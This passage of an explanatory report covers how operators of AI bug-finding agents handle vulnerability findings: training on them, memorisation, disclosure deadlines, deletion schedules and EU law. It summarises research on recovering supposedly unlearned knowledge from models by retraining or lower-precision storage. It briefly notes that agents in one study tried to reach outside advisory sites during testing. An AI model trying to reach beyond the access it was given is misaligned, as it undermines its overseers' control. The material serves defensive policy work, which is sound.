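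Rewording the report would not solve the problem. Wei and colleagues trained some models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies, and the private facts could still be retrieved. At high repetition, the larger model was better at recalling them from a name alone after training on paraphrases than after training on exact copies. An operator that asks an agent to rewrite its findings before training must therefore also remove the facts that identify each flaw.

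### Whether unlearning and filtering last

Unlearning is extra training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, but it often hides the knowledge instead. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which researchers retrained models on part of the removed material and then asked about the rest. More than 88 per cent of the knowledge came back. The knowledge can also return after harmless training on unrelated tasks or, according to *KUDA* (2026), when someone stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory.

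*AGT^AO* (2026) gives an example from computer security, in which a model was asked a question about Windows passwords and the answer depended on a length of 15 characters. After researchers applied an existing unlearning method, the model replied "Password length 15." A similar fragment would be enough for an attacker if it named the faulty function in the image library.

Unlearning can also damage knowledge that the laboratory wants to keep. Wei and colleagues tried three methods on their largest model, and none removed the chosen passages and biographies without harming similar ones. If the same is true of software flaws, making the model unlearn the palette bug could make it worse at finding other unchecked counts. The methods need a copy of the text to be removed, so an operator that had deleted its finding could not supply the exact text.

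Filtering text out before training lasts longer than adding protection afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best protection added afterwards. The attack was still modest, taking about 17 hours on two GPUs.

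Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting only the medical words and phrases inside them. When they deleted only the words and phrases, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they deleted whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

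In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a further defence. They removed medical documents from the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They measured how long each defence lasted by counting how many tokens of medical articles the model had to be trained on before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

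| Defence | Tokens needed to undo it, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed to undo it, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression improved greatly with size, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01 per cent of the larger model's training text.

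Here 100,000 tokens undid filtering, while 305 million did not in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped training once the model predicted medical articles well, which it might achieve partly by picking up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their larger models could answer specific questions. The question test is the closer comparison for an unrepaired flaw, because an attacker wants a particular fact.

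O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. Before publication, the palette bug fits that description because only a few records mention it and the operator knows where they are. The general ability to find flaws draws instead on a large amount of ordinary text about programming.

Filtering also failed to stop the models in *Deep Ignorance* from using dangerous information in the prompt. A bug-finding agent always has the code, including the flaw, in its prompt. An attacker would also have little trouble collecting material to restore the ability, because thousands of software flaws and their repairs are free to download. In biology, O'Brien and colleagues hope that the cost of good data will deter attackers, since a related group of datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

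### What companies promise about training

Anthropic leaves business customers' coding sessions out of training by default. When it announced Claude Opus 4.7, it also wrote that it had experimented with reducing the model's cyber abilities during training. That statement concerns only the model's abilities, so customers still need to ask what happens to particular findings, including those that Anthropic's own agents produce.

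Security platforms faced the same question from the researchers who send them reports. In January 2026, HackerOne launched a testing service whose agents were described as learning from a private collection of exploit knowledge built up over years of testing companies' systems. Researchers asked whether the collection included their reports, according to Xakep's *ИБ-специалисты заподозрили, что HackerOne использует их отчеты для обучения ИИ* (2026). HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, replied that neither the company nor its suppliers train generative models on researchers' reports or customers' confidential data. HackerOne also announced an update to its terms.

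Her answer did not explain the product description. Perhaps the agents look up past exploits in a database while they work, which leaves their weights unchanged. That would be consistent with the promise, but the database could still expose one customer's findings to another.

What these promises cover depends on their wording. Singh and Prins rule out training on "confidential customer or researcher data", which doesn't cover published reports. Bugcrowd's terms, as Xakep describes them, forbid third parties to train on its data, but that rule doesn't apply to Bugcrowd's own models. The head of a third platform, Intigriti, made an even vaguer promise, telling researchers that their work belongs to them. However, SC Media reports that both Bugcrowd and Intigriti have policies against training on researchers' data.

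A useful clause would cover the original reports and any practice tasks, summaries or artificial examples made from findings. It should also specify whether the promise ends when someone publishes the flaw.

### Telling recall from fresh discovery

To check whether a model has memorised a flaw, an operator can start by comparing the date of the public repair with the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. If the repair came first, the model may have seen it. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a set of known flaws in Java code, sorts its test cases this way for each model. Kim and colleagues did the same for Windows and estimated that at most 27 of 248 findings could reflect earlier exposure. Their agents also could not look up repairs while searching. Some tried to reach outside sites, such as Microsoft's advisory pages, but could not connect.

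Kim and colleagues then tested whether four models had found more of the flaws repaired before their training cutoffs, since they could have seen those repairs in training. The odds of finding a flaw repaired after a model's cutoff were 0.92 times the odds of finding one repaired before it. A ratio well below one would have suggested that the models were remembering repairs. But the margin of error ran from 0.46 to 1.83, so the test could have missed a substantial effect.

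The date test also fails to detect the kind of leak a retention policy is meant to prevent. Suppose a provider trains a new model on the operator's transcripts in March, the model reports the palette bug in June, and the maintainer repairs it in September. The test would count the report as a new discovery because no public repair existed when the model was trained.

Another approach is to withhold the program and see whether the model can still give the answer. *Reveree* (2026) did this with public hacking exercises, where the solver has to find hidden text called a flag. Given only a description, Claude Opus 4.7 produced the exact flag for 7.4 per cent of the exercises in one collection. This may have been only two flags, since the published percentages fit a set of 27 exercises. None of the models produced an exact flag from a second collection. A correct flag is strong evidence of recall,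 but a failure is only weak evidence against it, since the model might recognise the exercise once it sees the files.

*Reveree* also changes surface features that a model might have memorised, while leaving the underlying task the same. For the palette bug, a tester could rename load_palette, move it to another file and reorder the surrounding code. If the model then misses the bug, it may have been relying on memory, or the new names may have made the code harder to understand. When Kim and colleagues removed function names and similar labels from the Windows programs, GPT-6 Sol found 37 per cent fewer bugs. The tester therefore needs to make the same changes to a comparison group of flaws that the model cannot have seen. If renaming cuts successes from 14 to 6 out of 20 for older flaws, but only from 12 to 10 for the comparison group, recall probably explains part of the larger drop. The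 test can still miss recall, because a model may recognise code by its structure.

An operator can use invented flaws to check whether a provider trains on the operator's transcripts. It could write 40 small fictional libraries, each with a flaw in one of ten functions, and choose 20 at random for its agents to examine through the provider's service. The other 20 stay on a machine that no provider can reach. When the provider releases its next model, the operator describes each library to the model without showing the code and asks which function has the flaw. Guessing would give about two correct answers in each group. If the model gave nine correct answers for the libraries the agents examined and two for the others, that would be strong evidence that the provider had trained on the transcripts.

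A negative result would be much weaker evidence. Wei and colleagues tested how well standard methods can tell which texts a model trained on. They used a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method scored between 0.55 and 0.58 for texts that appeared once, depending on the type of text, and the best scores rose to between 0.81 and 0.94 for texts that appeared 16 times. A provider could therefore train on each planted flaw once without the test detecting it. The provider might also filter out the fictional libraries but keep the real ones.

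### Three rules for training

| Rule | What later models can learn from | Defensive value given up |
|---|---|---|
| Never train on findings | Only what others publish | The agent's route to each flaw, its failed attempts and its false alarms |
| Train only after the repair is widely installed | Full records of repaired flaws | Months or years of delay, and everything that never gets a repair |
| Train on general patterns only | Common mistakes, shown in invented code | Flaws that depend on the details of a large program |

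A ban on training is the easiest rule to explain to a client. It excludes less material than it first seems to, because the model can still learn from published advisories, but it does exclude whatever those advisories leave out. For example, Cloudflare's validation rejected about 8,700 candidates, which could help teach a model to raise fewer false alarms and so save reviewers time.

Waiting for the repair before training on a finding preserves most of its value if maintainers fix the flaw quickly, but many flaws take longer. Of the findings that Anthropic had reported by November 2026, at most 12 per cent would have qualified for training under this rule. The operator has to hold a transcript that mentions several flaws until the slowest repair is finished, which took 335 days in the Mozilla breach. Rejected candidates never get a repair, and some of them may be real, so the operator needs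 a separate rule for those. If a repair later turns out to be incomplete, the operator cannot remove the finding from the model's weights.

Training on general patterns avoids the wait. A laboratory can write a small program that repeats the mistake behind the palette bug in a different setting, such as a font reader, and train on that. As with the general lessons in memory files, someone must check that the example doesn't reveal the original flaw. But invented programs are simpler than real ones, and a short example can't easily reproduce a C flaw that depends on many separate functions.

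A laboratory could also keep a separate model for trusted defenders. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions a technique that produces two versions of a model, one with a dangerous ability and one without. This approach makes sense for abilities, but a memorised flaw would still be available to every trusted user, most of whom have no reason to know about it.

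The best default is to ban training on findings from a client's private code, and only the client should be able to lift the ban. For public software, an operator can reasonably train on general patterns until users have the fix, and on full records after that. Attackers can study the fix by then, so training on full records reveals little that is new.

The operator doesn't have to keep the original transcripts while it waits for users to get the repair. Afterwards, it can run its agents again on the old version of the faulty code and train on the new transcripts. The new run costs money, and someone has to check the transcripts before training because they may still mention other flaws. But since the operator can produce new transcripts, possible use in training is a poor reason to store the originals for a year.

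## When to delete, and what must be kept longer

An operator that isn't saving transcripts for training could delete everything after a fixed period, such as 30 days. This rule is easy to automate, but it doesn't consider whether the flaw has been fixed or reported. If users have the palette repair by day 10, the operator has to keep the crashing picture secure for another 20 days with little benefit. If nobody has told the maintainer by day 30, the operator may delete the only record anyone could use to warn them.

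### Tying deletion to the state of the flaw

It is better to delete each copy when a change in the flaw's state means nobody needs it any more. Once the operator has reported the palette bug, it can delete scratch files and exported lists, but it must keep one full record to answer the maintainer's questions. Once the maintainer has released a working fix, the operator can delete the transcript, because nobody needs the agent's reasoning to write one. The operator should keep the reproducer until users have installed the fix, because it shows whether a machine is still vulnerable. After publication, the operator no longer has to protect the published details. A rejected finding goes through none of these stages, so it needs its own rule.

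The operator must still protect the reproducer after the patch is released, because attackers target systems that have not yet installed it, according to Xiao, Abbott and colleagues in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026).

In one of its bug-bounty programmes, Google will automatically publish reports that earned $10,000 or more, but no sooner than 30 days after the flaw is fixed (*Expanding Transparency*). The rule covers reports submitted from 1 December 2026. Before publication, researchers can propose edits to remove cookies, identifiers and other sensitive content.

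Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for flaws, now instead discloses them on a fixed date, whether or not a fix exists. The team often exchanged several messages with a vendor before they agreed whether a bug was fixed, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Vendors have also started to disable faulty code temporarily instead of patching it, which makes it harder to decide whether a bug is fixed.

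In many of these cases, an operator can decide whether to delete a record by running the reproducer on the released version. If the image still crashes the library, the fix has failed. If the crash has stopped only because the maintainer disabled palette support, the flaw could return if that feature is re-enabled, so the operator should keep the record.

Every record also needs a review date, in case nobody updates its state. On that date a person should decide what happens to the finding, and software should not delete it automatically.

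### How long a reported flaw stays secret

Anthropic aims to publish critical and high-severity flaws 30 days after reporting them and all others after 45 days, or when a patch is released, whichever comes first. These deadlines apply to reports sent on or after 1 January 2027, and earlier reports keep the 90-day deadline. If a maintainer is making progress as the deadline approaches, Anthropic may allow 14 more days. The target for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting is 7 days, which may be extended by 7 more.

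| | Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | 90 days | 30 days | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | No fixed deadline |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days | The same as for severe flaws | No fixed deadline |
| Flaws under attack | 7 days | 7 days | A separate Google policy | May publish without consent |
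| Wait between a patch and full details | 45 days | 30 days | None | No fixed period |
| Maintainer doesn't reply | Outside coordinator after 30 days | Outside coordinator after 15 days | The normal deadline applies | May publish without consent |

Anthropic's reasons for the change are that models now help write repairs and that different models increasingly find the same bugs. The overlap among serious flaws in the Windows tests supports the second reason. The first is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's figures, because the company knows of repairs for only 12 per cent of the findings it has reported.

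VulnCheck complained in June that Anthropic's policy contradicted itself, because the company promised both to share details once a patch was released and to wait 45 days before giving full technical details. The new policy contains the same two promises but shortens the wait to 30 days. Presumably Anthropic will publish a limited account when the patch is released and the full details after the wait. If a patch came out on day 29, the full details could stay secret until day 59, so the records could still be harmful after a 30-day deadline.

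Anthropic will agree a separate, longer timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. The new deadlines also exclude AI findings that no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic has not said which deadline applies to those findings. This exception could be large, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without the outside firms' check, although its own staff may have reviewed some of them.

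OpenAI does not commit to a disclosure timetable and usually waits for the maintainer's consent before publishing. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw, or the maintainer cannot be reached or has not acted diligently. OpenAI explained in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that its models would probably find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to resolve. An open-ended policy is easier on maintainers, but the records of a neglected flaw may stay sensitive for years unless the operator sets its own review date.

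Short deadlines also have critics. The researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers will "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Vendors told Google Project Zero that a harsh deadline could make them fix the bugs it reported before more severe ones. Deadlines worked well in earlier years. Of 1,927 reports since February 2015, vendors had fixed 96.9 per cent within 90 days or a 14-day grace period, according to Google Project Zero (2019). But that was about 430 reports a year, while Anthropic sent more than 3,000 in under six months of 2026.

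### How much of Anthropic's backlog is still sensitive

Anthropic's November counts break down its 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities by state. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 of those. Maintainers had received 1,862 findings after that review and 3,225 directly.

| State on 2 November 2026 | Calculation | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, with a known repair | | 629 |
| Reported, with no known repair | 5,087 − 629 | 4,458 |
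| Confirmed by a firm but not reported | 6,009 − 1,862 | 4,147 |
| Neither reviewed by a firm nor reported | 37,966 − 6,376 − 3,225 | 28,365 |
| Rejected by a firm | 6,376 − 6,009 | 367 |

The three middle rows total 36,970 findings, or 97 per cent of all candidates. Many of these must be duplicates or mistakes, and maintainers may have fixed others without Anthropic noticing. Treating any of them as harmless without checking would still be unsafe.

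Nobody knows how many of the 28,365 unreviewed candidates are real. If the firms' 94.2 per cent confirmation rate held for them, about 26,700 would be, but Anthropic sends its most severe findings to the firms first, so the rest may be weaker. Results from curl suggest a much lower rate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, analysed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. If only six in 34 of the unreviewed candidates were real, there would be about 5,000. One project is a poor guide to hundreds of others, but even 5,000 is more than the number of reported findings without a known repair.

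The backlog has also grown. On 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings and knew of patches for 97, leaving 1,499. Over the next 164 days, the backlog roughly tripled to 4,458, while maintainers patched about three findings a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

### Why deleting an unreported finding can do harm

A strict 30-day limit would delete most of these candidates before anyone had looked at them, so nobody would be warned about any real vulnerabilities among them. The outside firms reviewed an average of about 17 a day over the year. At that rate, they would need about four and a half years to clear the queue.

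If an operator runs its agents again when reviewers have time, the new run may miss some bugs that the earlier run found, especially the harder ones, as Cloudflare's early runs did. The bugs lost this way would tend to be the ones attackers could exploit for longest, because honest researchers are also slow to find them.

Keeping the records helps users only if the operator gets enough of the flaws repaired. Suppose an operator has a list of 1,000 real, unreported flaws, there is a 2 per cent chance that someone steals the whole list this year, and attackers will independently find 10 per cent of the flaws. Deleting the list prevents the theft of 20 flaws on average, but attackers still find 100. Keeping the list and getting a fifth of the flaws repaired before attackers find them protects users from about 20 of those 100, which roughly balances the risk of theft. These percentages are invented,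 but an operator can use the same calculation to work out how many repairs would justify keeping the list.

An operator that cannot review candidates as fast as its agent finds them should slow the search, or ask maintainers whether they want unreviewed reports. If it keeps a candidate for later review, one encrypted record with a working reproducer is enough.

### Reasons to keep some records after a repair

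Maintainers and operators can disagree about when a report arrived, who found the flaw first or how severe it was. Under Anthropic's new policy, severity also affects the deadline, and Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer's rating. If Anthropic rated a flaw high and the maintainer rates it medium, the deadline could move from 30 days to 45. The operator should therefore record who gave each rating and when.

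Few of these disputes require the reproducer. For flaws that are still secret, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) lists only a reference number, the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline. An operator could keep those details, the severity ratings and a hash of each message, and ask the maintainer for the full report if a dispute arises. If the maintainer might not cooperate, the operator should keep the messages themselves.

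Investigators may need records long after a repair. F5 learned how serious one of its flaws was about five months after patching it, and the thief in the Mozilla case may have had access for nearly two years. Keeping the action and access logs for two years would have covered all of the Mozilla period, but keeping them for only six months would have lost most of it.

An actual or expected lawsuit can override any deletion schedule. In US federal courts, the duty to preserve relevant evidence generally begins when a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit. That may be before any court order, though a court can also order preservation, as one did in *The New York Times*'s case against OpenAI. If someone exploits the palette bug on day 60 and the victims threaten to sue, the operator must stop deleting records that may be relevant.

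Such a legal hold should be as narrow as the operator's lawyers will allow. If each finding has its own encryption key, the operator can preserve the palette finding's key and let the other deletions continue. It can also move the preserved records to storage that only the lawyers and one technical custodian can open. But holding a shared transcript also preserves the details of every other flaw from that session. When the hold ends, the normal rules should apply again immediately.

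### What EU law requires in December 2026

The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is not yet in force. The rules for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Pala in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026).

Most bug-finding agents will probably fall outside the high-risk rules even then. The high-risk areas include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and migration, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, and searching code for flaws is not on the list. An agent used in a power station might count as a "safety component". According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the 2026 amendments narrowed this term, so a feature that merely assists users is not automatically high-risk if its failure would not endanger health or safety. Recital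 55 of the Act also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent that can change the settings of live equipment would need closer legal review.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products, as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains in *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell affected users. The duty covers products already on the market, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*.

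The Act imposes this duty only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw in a system without its owner's permission, according to the definition quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026). An agent's discovery of a flaw doesn't trigger the duty, and neither does a crash in the operator's own sandbox.

The duty falls on the manufacturer, meaning whoever markets the product under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A security firm that finds the palette bug in somebody else's library therefore has no duty to report it under these rules. A company that runs agents on its own products must report if it learns of an attack. A firm that sells its bug-finding agent as software is the manufacturer of that agent, so it must report attacks that exploit flaws in the agent. Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect*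 puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A theft of findings might also be reportable. Manufacturers must report severe incidents that affect the security of their products, and Brombach notes that a break-in limited to internal systems counts if it could lead to a compromise of products in use. A stolen list of unrepaired flaws in a company's own products could well qualify. The company would have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to give an initial assessment, which would be very difficult without a log of which findings the thief opened.

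These reporting rules don't set a period for keeping an agent's logs, but a manufacturer needs enough evidence to write the reports and show when it learned of the attack. Reporting also creates copies that the manufacturer cannot delete. The national response team that first receives a notification normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, and ENISA receives a copy.

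From 11 December 2027, Article 13 of the Act will also require manufacturers to document vulnerabilities they learn of and to keep a product's technical documentation for at least ten years. That documentation will probably need only a description of the flaw and its repair, not the transcript or reproducer. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that open-source software stewards (organisations that support open-source projects) will also have to report exploited flaws from the same date.

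### A schedule for one finding

Suppose a security firm's agent finds the palette bug in 2027 while testing a client's product, and the firm follows Anthropic's new deadlines. The agent files the finding on day 0. A reviewer confirms it on day 4 and rates its severity high. The firm reports it on day 5, which sets a deadline of day 35. The maintainer is making progress and asks for more time, so the firm extends the deadline to day 49.

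The maintainer releases a fix on day 45, and the firm publishes full details on day 75. By day 100, the client has installed the fix and the main Linux distributions have shipped it. The client keeps each backup of its test machine for 300 days, and the firm keeps backups of encryption keys for seven days.

| Stored copy | What triggers deletion | Longest life | Who confirms deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
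| Working context | The session ends | Day 0 | The engineer who runs the agents |
| Scratch files and crash inputs | The saved reproducer works on a fresh machine | Day 4 | The reviewer |
| Exported lists | The meeting that needed them ends | 7 days each | The database administrator, from the export log |
| Model provider's copy | The provider's 30-day limit passes | Day 34, or up to two years if flagged | The provider, in writing |
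| Project memory | The client's job ends | Day 60 | The project manager |
| Encrypted transcript | 30 days pass after a successful repair | Day 82, including key backups | The two key holders |
| Findings database: location, cause and reproducer | Users have the repair | Day 107, including key backups | The database administrator and a second person |
| Reproducer on the client's test machine | The client has installed the repair everywhere | Day 100 | The client's security manager |
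| Backups of that test machine | Each backup reaches 300 days | Day 400 | The client's backup administrator |
| Maintainer's copy of the report | The maintainer decides | No limit | Nobody at the firm |
| Action log and access log | Each entry reaches two years | Beyond day 730 | An auditor |
| Hash commitment and published details | None | Permanent | Nobody |

The client's engineers need the picture that triggers the crash until day 100 to test their machines, but a backup made that day lasts until day 400. If they had kept the picture out of the backups, or encrypted it with the finding's key, the last readable reproducer held by the firm or the client would have been gone by day 107. The contract should therefore cover the client's backups as well as the firm's.

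The table assumes that the transcript mentions only this flaw and that the job involved no training on findings. If a transcript mentions several flaws, the firm has to wait for the slowest repair before deleting the transcript, unless it can safely separate the parts.

The same job produces two other findings. Validation fails to reproduce one, a suspected flaw in the animation loader. The firm reports the other to the maintainer of a small font library, who never answers.

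| Day | Rejected finding | Maintainer who never replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent files the finding | The agent files the finding |
| 4–5 | Validation fails; the firm deletes the scratch files and keeps one encrypted record | The firm confirms and reports the finding |
| 20 | No change | After 15 days without an answer, the firm contacts an outside coordinator |
| 35 | The model provider's copy has expired, unless flagged | The firm publishes a warning and a workaround but holds back the reproducer |
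| 90 | A different model tries again and fails; the firm destroys the key | The firm checks whether anyone has released a repair |
| 97 | The last key backup expires; only the reason for rejection remains | The firm keeps the reproducer and checks again every 90 days |
| 400 | The reason for rejection is still in the action log | The coordinator takes over the reproducer, and the firm destroys its own copy |

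The firm can skip the second attempt and delete the details on day 4 if it has clear proof that the flaw is not real, for example because the agent created the bug itself.

Maintainers often do not respond to reports. By November, they had not acknowledged 1,452 of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported, though some of those reports were recent. For important open-source projects, the coordinator could be Akrites, a shared security response team that the Linux Foundation launched in June 2026. *Policy Pulse* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its roughly 20 founding members. Before the firm destroys its reproducer on day 400, it should ask the coordinator to check that the coordinator's copy opens and runs. Otherwise, whoever repairs the font library may have no reliable way to test the repair.

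### Checking that deletion worked

A deletion command can succeed without removing every copy of a file. Many cloud storage services can keep earlier versions, so an engineer may delete the picture that causes the crash and leave yesterday's version available. A second person should confirm the deletion by searching for the content independently. The action log should then record the finding number, the type of copy, the time and both people's names.

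Different kinds of files need different searches. A SHA-256 fingerprint finds exact copies of the picture under any name, but misses a copy with even one byte changed. Searching for a distinctive sequence of bytes from the malformed palette can also find altered copies and copies inside larger files. Compression changes the bytes, so the software must unpack compressed archives before searching them. It can't search the contents of an encrypted archive unless someone has the password.

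Crash files are easy to forget because the operating system creates them, often outside the agent's working folder. When the picture crashes the library, the system may save a core dump, a copy of the program's memory that can include the whole picture. Some systems send crash reports to an outside company. Validation, repair testing and the client's final checks can each create more crash files. The firm should turn off automatic crash uploads before testing starts, then use the action log to find every machine that ran the reproducer and delete the crash files from it.

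A restored backup can undo a successful deletion. Suppose the client's test machine fails on day 130 and an engineer restores the backup from day 90. The deleted picture returns, and the deletion software may not remove it again because the task is marked as complete. To prevent this, the client can keep a list of deleted finding numbers and file fingerprints outside its backups, and repeat every deletion before anyone uses the restored machine. Restoring a key server needs even more care, because one old key could make every encrypted copy of a finding readable again.

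The firm can catch some deletion failures by counting, each morning, the records that are past their deletion date and not under a legal hold. The count should be zero, and a rising count usually means that the deletion software has stopped. Because the count relies on the firm's own list of records, it misses copies that were never listed, so the firm also needs to plant fake findings containing invented words and search for those words.

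If a search finds a copy that should have been deleted, the firm should check the access log before deleting it. Someone may have opened or copied the file after its deletion date, in which case the maintainer may need a warning if users still don't have the fix. The firm should also check for leftover copies of other findings it deleted the same way, because a forgotten crash folder probably holds files from more than one flaw.
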